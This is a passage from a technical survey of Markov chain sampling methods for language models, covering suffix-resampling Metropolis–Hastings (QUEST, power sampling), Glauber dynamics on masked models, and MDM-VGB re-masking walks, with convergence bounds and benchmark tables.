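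In the earlier example of 1,000-token responses with a 1% chance of a violation at each token, the chain accepts about 10% of its proposals, a seemingly good rate, but nearly all the accepted proposals rewrite at most the last few hundred tokens. The chain replaces its first token about once in 23 million steps.

Convergence time can grow exponentially with response length, even when only two responses are permitted. Suppose the reference model writes H random bits and the rule permits only the all-zero and all-one strings. To move between them, the chain must cut at the first position and then write H particular bits, which happens on average once in H × 2^H steps. For H = 20, that is about 21 million steps, whereas next-token reweighting with exact values would produce a perfect sample in 20 steps.

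From any response, the chain moves to each y′ with probability at least π*(y′)/(H C_whole), where C_whole is the coverage coefficient for whole responses. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the target by at most 1 − 1/(H C_whole). This is the rate in the two-string example, so the chain cannot be much slower than it is there. The earlier lower bound for samplers that score only finished responses also applies, so no choice of cuts makes the chain fast on every problem.

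### QUEST

*QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of chain for machine translation, with an automatic estimate of translation quality as the reward. Earlier chains for text changed one word at a time. When Faria and colleagues drew 25,000 proposals for one translation, changing a single token almost always lowered the reward, while rewriting everything after a chosen point raised it about half the time.

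They derive the acceptance rule above, but their main experiments use a target proportional to exp(r/β) alone, without π_ref. The acceptance ratio then has an extra factor, the old ending's probability under π_ref divided by the new one's. For large β, nonsense strings would hold most of this target's probability unless their scores were extremely low, because they vastly outnumber good translations. A short chain whose proposals all come from a translation model never runs long enough for nonsense to dominate its samples. In a preliminary comparison, the target with π_ref gave about the same quality and slightly less variety.

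The main tests covered translation between English and either German or Russian, in both directions, with two 7-billion-parameter models. They compared a chain run for 128 steps with 128 independent samples. On a second quality metric, the chain gave a better trade-off between quality and variety in six of the eight settings, with gains of up to two points for English and Russian. For German to English, independent samples did better on the second metric, although the chain did better on the metric used as the reward. Over-optimisation would produce that pattern, and Faria and colleagues point to the limits of the reward.

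The chain generated about half as many tokens as independent sampling but took six hours instead of one, because its steps must run one after another and each one calls a large scoring model.

Accepted changes clustered at the ends of sentences, more so for small β, as expected from the calculation for the first token. Faria and colleagues list slow mixing as a limitation and suggest running several chains in parallel. Their published pseudocode records only accepted proposals, but Metropolis–Hastings requires counting the current response again after each rejection. In the toy case, leaving out those repeats would lower the share of 00 from 1/3 to 5/19 (about 26%), because proposals from 00 are rejected more often.

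### Better proposals

A chain can use value estimates to make better proposals without letting their errors affect its stationary distribution. Suppose next-token reweighting writes the new ending, and the scores of complete responses are exact. The general rule then compares the products of

W(s)/V̂(s)

along the new and old endings, where W(s) is again the average estimate one token later. These are the same corrections that particle methods use as weights.

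*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, by Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, uses a grammar mask to generate proposals, so every proposal is valid. In the toy case, masked sampling proposes 00 half the time, and a chain at 10 or 11 accepts it with probability 1/2. If the chain rewrites the whole response at every step, the probability of 00 goes from 1/2 to 3/8 to 11/32, and the error shrinks by a factor of four per step.

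Gonzalez and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the cut: uniformly, more often where the model is uncertain, or always at the start. With Llama 3.1 8B and ten steps on the tasks from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, these reduced the measured divergence from the target by factors of 2.1, 2.4 and 5.1, respectively, compared with masking alone. The ratios are only a rough guide, because the measured divergence differs from the true one by an unknown constant.

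Starting over every time was therefore the best choice, even though it keeps nothing from the previous response. For example, under the earlier grammar that permits 00000 and five-bit strings starting with 1, the mask produces 00000 about half the time, and any cut after the first position produces it again. A chain with uniform cuts therefore leaves 00000 with a probability of about 1/10 per step, compared with 1/2 for a chain that always starts over.

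The second test measured how useful the generated files were for finding software bugs. The model wrote 100 test files for a database engine, and a program then mutated them for an hour to run as much of the engine's code as possible. Only 2 of 500 unconstrained files were valid. Files from the mask reached 28.3% of the code's branches, files from ASAp 29.9%, and files from the chain that cuts at uncertain positions 33.7%. But among the three chains, those closer to the target distribution reached slightly less of the code. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that small variants of one file may suit this kind of testing better than faithful samples. They tested one model and two programs.

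### A power of the model's own likelihood

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) applies Metropolis–Hastings without a reward. The target is proportional to π_ref(y)^α with α = 4, so the tilt is π_ref(y)^(α−1). The motivation is that responses with higher probability under a model are more often correct, and that reinforcement learning may largely teach a model to prefer these responses.

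Sampling from the power target is different from sampling at low temperature, which raises each next-token probability to the power α and rescales at every step. Suppose a model writes *ab* with probability 0.44 and *ba* and *bb* with probability 0.28 each. With α = 2, responses drawn from the power target start with *a* 55% of the time, because *ab* is the most likely response. Low-temperature sampling starts with *a* only 38% of the time, because *b* is the more likely first token. (This example is adapted from Karan and Du, whose probabilities add up to 0.9.) Low-temperature sampling is next-token reweighting with V̂(s) = π_ref(s)^(α−1), an estimate that would be right if the rest of the response were certain given s.

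Karan and Du grow a response in blocks of 192 tokens. After adding each block, they run ten Metropolis–Hastings steps on the text so far, with uniform cuts and low-temperature proposals. Growing the text in blocks means that the chain revisits early tokens while the response is still short. The comparison below includes GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which trained each model on math problems:

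| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, code | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, math | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, code | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary sampling comes from the lower temperature, which requires no extra computation. On math, the chain adds another 3 to 6 points for these two models. The large advantage over GRPO on code with Phi is weak evidence for the sampler, because GRPO training on math had made Phi worse at code. Power sampling did keep more variety than GRPO. With many attempts per problem, it solved about as many problems as the model without GRPO training.

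The method generates about N T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of steps per block, T is the response length and B is the block size. This is 8.8 times as many for the average math response of 679 tokens, and would be 40 times as many for a response of 3,072 tokens.

Ten steps per block are unlikely to bring the chain close to its target, and there is evidence that the gains don't depend on reaching it. Karan and Du found that accuracy hardly changed for α above 2. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) concludes that current power samplers in effect search for likely text and are largely insensitive to α, so the power distribution does not explain their results.

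The gains also vary by model and task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the same sampler to Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most probable token. On 90 problems from earlier years, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition doubled to 13%. Language models often assign high probability to repetitive text, so favouring probable text may increase repetition.

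### Choosing where to cut

A mathematical solution may depend on one early decision, such as which method of proof to use. A uniformly chosen cut usually falls after that decision, so resampling rewrites only the details. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) cut more often where the entropy of the model's next-token distribution has just risen. On math problems, 63% of the final answers were distinct when restarting at such positions, compared with 47% when restarting where the entropy had not risen.

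The stationary distribution stays the same if the acceptance rule accounts for the new cuts. Suppose each position has a weight that depends only on the text before it. The probability of cutting y at a given position is then that position's weight divided by S(y), the sum of the weights along y. Two responses that agree up to the cut have the same weight there, so the weight cancels and the correction is S(y)/S(y′). When all the weights are equal, this is the earlier correction for length.

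Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu prove that these cuts help in a simplified tree with k decisions per response, where entropy rises only at the decisions. Their chain takes on the order of k steps to converge, while uniform cuts need at least on the order of H/b steps, where b is the position of the first decision. They assume that all paths through the tree are about equally likely under both the target and the proposals. The result therefore covers only the slowdown from cutting in the wrong place. It does not cover cases like the two-string example, where the chain rejects almost every proposal.

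They also compared several power samplers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH, 500 problems | Code | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low temperature | 68.3% | 55.8% | 6.4% |
| chain with uniform cuts | 73.1% | 59.8% | 9.5% |
| chain with entropy-based cuts | 79.0% | 59.9% | 13.1% |
| particle method | 78.9% | 55.2% | 11.8% |

On the MATH problems, better cuts doubled the chain's gain over low-temperature sampling, but the chain still only matched the particle method, which Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu had to implement themselves. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also attribute slow mixing to uniform cuts and use entropy to choose better ones.

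*Power-SMC* (2026) reports that a particle method was 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis–Hastings and at least as accurate in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task. The particle method may not reach the power distribution either. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* reports that the method's effective number of particles fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens.

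### Resampling one position of a masked model

A masked language model such as BERT learns to predict a hidden token from the text on both sides, so it can replace one token and keep the rest, whereas a left-to-right model has to rewrite everything after the change. This suggests a simple Markov chain in which each step picks a position at random, masks its token, and draws a replacement from the model. Physicists call this Glauber dynamics, and statisticians call it Gibbs sampling.

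If the model's predictions are the conditional probabilities of some joint distribution over texts, the chain satisfies detailed balance with respect to that distribution. The proof is the same as for cutting, with "everything except position i" in place of "everything before position i". To sample from a tilted version of the distribution, the chain can again accept each change with probability min(1, τ(y′)/τ(y)).

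*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) shows that real masked models have no such joint distribution. The test changes two tokens of a text, one after the other, and adds up the changes in the model's log-probability. If the model had a joint distribution, the total would be the same whichever token changed first. For five BERT-family models, the totals for the two orders differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average, a factor of about two in probability.

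The chain still converges to a single stationary distribution, because every replacement has positive probability. But that distribution may not match the model's predictions. Suppose a response has two bits. When the model predicts the first bit from the second, it gives probability 0.9 to the bits being equal, but when it predicts the second from the first, it gives probability 0.9 to their being different. The chain then tends to cycle from 00 to 01, 11, 10 and back to 00. In the long run, each string has probability 1/4, so the bits are equal half the time, which matches neither prediction. If the chain updated the bits in turn instead of at random, the long-run distribution would also depend on which bit it had updated last.

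When a masked model's predictions are inconsistent, the acceptance rule also fails to give the chain's original distribution reweighted by the tilt. If we forbid 01 in this example and reject every move to it, the chain can no longer complete the cycle, so it spends 89% of its time at 00, 10% at 10 and 1% at 11. Reweighting the original distribution would give each of these strings probability 1/3.

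### Fast and slow mixing in masked models

How fast the resampling chain converges depends on how strongly tokens influence each other. Let c be the largest total influence on any one position, where the influence of another position is the greatest change in total variation distance that replacing its token can cause. Sana and colleagues prove that if c < 1, the chain comes within distance δ of its stationary distribution after at most

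H/(1 − c) × (log H + log(1/δ))

steps. The proof runs two copies of the chain and updates the same position in both. On average, each update then reduces the number of positions at which they differ.

For BERT, this condition holds only at temperatures so high that the text is meaningless. Temperature 1 leaves the model's predictions unchanged. On one 14-token sentence, c was at least 1.04 at temperature 10 and at least 0.94 at temperature 11. In practice, mixing became fast at much lower temperatures, around 1.5 to 2 for the related model RoBERTa.

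At low temperatures, the chain can get stuck. Suppose every token replacement that leads out of some set of texts scores at least Δ below the token it replaces. Each step then leaves the set with probability at most |V| exp(−Δ/temperature), where |V| is the vocabulary size. If the set has at most half of the stationary probability, the mixing time grows at least in proportion to exp(Δ/temperature).

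Sana and colleagues ran 30 BERT chains for 10,000 steps at temperature 1 and found 17 traps, which lasted 671 steps on average. One chain spent 4,950 steps at a row of full stops. The theorem is too weak to predict this, since its lower bound for that trap is less than one step. They also examined 200 samples of 100-token text, each with 90 exclamation marks. In every sample, the expected number of exclamation marks rose at the next step, which suggests that escape times grow exponentially with length.

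### Re-masking any position

The masked-model chain keeps its text complete except for the token it is replacing. MDM-VGB, a walk by Jeon and colleagues, can mask many positions at once. It uses a masked diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked response. A state z gives each of the H positions either a token or a mask, so the toy case has nine states. In the basic version, each move reveals one token or re-masks one. As before, V(z) is the average tilt of the completions of z.

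The walk uses edge weights, as VGB does. Let p be a state with k revealed tokens, let c be the same state with one more token revealed, and let π_ref(c) be the probability that a response from the reference model has all of c's revealed tokens. If c is not complete, the edge between p and c has weight

π_ref(c) V̂(c) V̂(p)^λ / C(H − 1, k),

where λ ≥ 0 is a setting and C(H − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from H − 1. If c is complete, the weight is the same but without V̂(p)^λ, and V̂(c) is the exact tilt.

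As before, each state's stationary probability is proportional to the sum of its edge weights. A complete response y has H edges, one for each position that the walk could mask, and each has weight π_ref(y)τ(y), since C(H − 1, H − 1) = 1. The total, H π_ref(y)τ(y), is proportional to π*(y), so errors in the other estimates again cancel. The weights at complete responses leave out V̂(p)^λ because it would bring those errors back.

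The binomial factor is needed because each response has so many partly masked versions. A response of 20 tokens has 184,756 versions with ten tokens masked. Without the factor, and with exact values and λ = 0, complete responses would have only 2^(−H) of the stationary probability. With the factor, every level of the graph has the same total edge weight, and complete responses have 1/(2H), as in VGB. Jeon and colleagues also show that the walk would converge exponentially slowly without the factor.

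When the walk masks a position, it chooses one uniformly at random if λ = 0. If λ > 0, it is more likely to mask positions whose removal leaves a state with a higher estimated value, so it tends to mask a wrong bracket that spoils an otherwise good string. However, the first position it masks from a complete response is uniformly random for any λ.

### A quadratic bound, and what it assumes

Suppose the scores of complete responses are exact, every other estimate is within a factor κ of the true value, and all these estimates lie between m and M. Starting from the fully masked state, the walk then needs a number of steps of order

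(M/m)^(2λ) κ⁴ H²,

up to a logarithm. The proof compares the masked-state graph with the generation trees for all possible orders of filling positions. Adding up the edge weights of those trees gives the masked-state graph with λ = 0, because 1/C(H − 1, k) is proportional to the number of orders that contain a given edge. Each tree has the conductance bound derived earlier, and the combined graph inherits it.

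When λ = 0, the bound is the same as VGB's. When λ > 0, the factor (M/m)^(2λ) can be very large. For example, if the rule permits only one string of random bits, values range from 2^(−H) to 1/2, so the bound is exponential in H. Jeon and colleagues call the assumption mild because implementations usually clip their estimates, but clipping very low estimates makes them too high, which increases κ.

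The proof also assumes that the model's predictions all come from one joint distribution, so that π_ref(z) doesn't depend on the order in which the walk revealed the tokens. The BERT-type models that Sana and colleagues tested violate this assumption. If a masked diffusion model also violates it, the edge weights are not well defined, and MDM-VGB's stationary distribution may differ from π* even with perfect scores.

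### Generating and editing

Jeon and colleagues tested the walk on small scientific design problems and puzzles. The methods had a budget of about 16 unguided responses. Success meant a score in the top 5% of unguided outputs for molecules and DNA, a close match to a required shape for proteins, and a correct grid for Sudoku:

| Method | Molecules | DNA | Proteins | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
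| unguided | 3.2% | 4.1% | 8.7% | 92.9% |
| best of 16 | 41.0% | 50.0% | 73.7% | 99.3% |
| guided, without re-masking | 39.1% | 5.8% | 15.0% | 86.9% |
| MDM-VGB | 61.3% | 41.1% | 62.0% | 92.0% |
| MDM-VGB with momentum | 90.6% | 70.5% | 82.0% | 100.0% |

Guidance with re-masking did much better than guidance alone, but without momentum, the walk beat best-of-16 only on molecules. On sentences without the letter "e", all three guided methods always succeeded, and a language model gave them similar quality ratings, between 5.7 and 5.9. These tests measure success and quality, not closeness to π*. In practice, the sampler stops after reaching a few complete responses.

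The walk can also start from a finished response and repair it. In the comparison with VGB on faulty bracket strings, Jeon and colleagues found:

| Method | Repaired | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| VGB | 25.6% | 128 |
| VGB with momentum | 80.9% | 76 |
| MDM-VGB | 99.4% | 30 |
| MDM-VGB with momentum | 97.5% | 26 |

Moderate values of λ worked best here. Large ones led to fewer moves but also fewer correct repairs.

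Editing also beat generating from scratch on the scientific tasks, with success rates of 97.7% versus 82.0% for proteins and 88.5% versus 70.5% for DNA. The editing runs started with an advantage, since their initial responses all scored above the 60th percentile of unguided outputs. They also returned the best response they found, so they worked as a search rather than a sampler.

The convergence bound offers little support for editing. Starting from a valid but very unlikely response can multiply the number of steps by about H. If the initial response breaks a hard rule, its tilt and all its edge weights are zero, so the first move is undefined. Masking a random position is a natural way to start, but if the response has several mistakes, the masked response may still have no valid completion. The walk can then reach a valid response only if the value estimates are inaccurate, because exact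 values would be zero there too.
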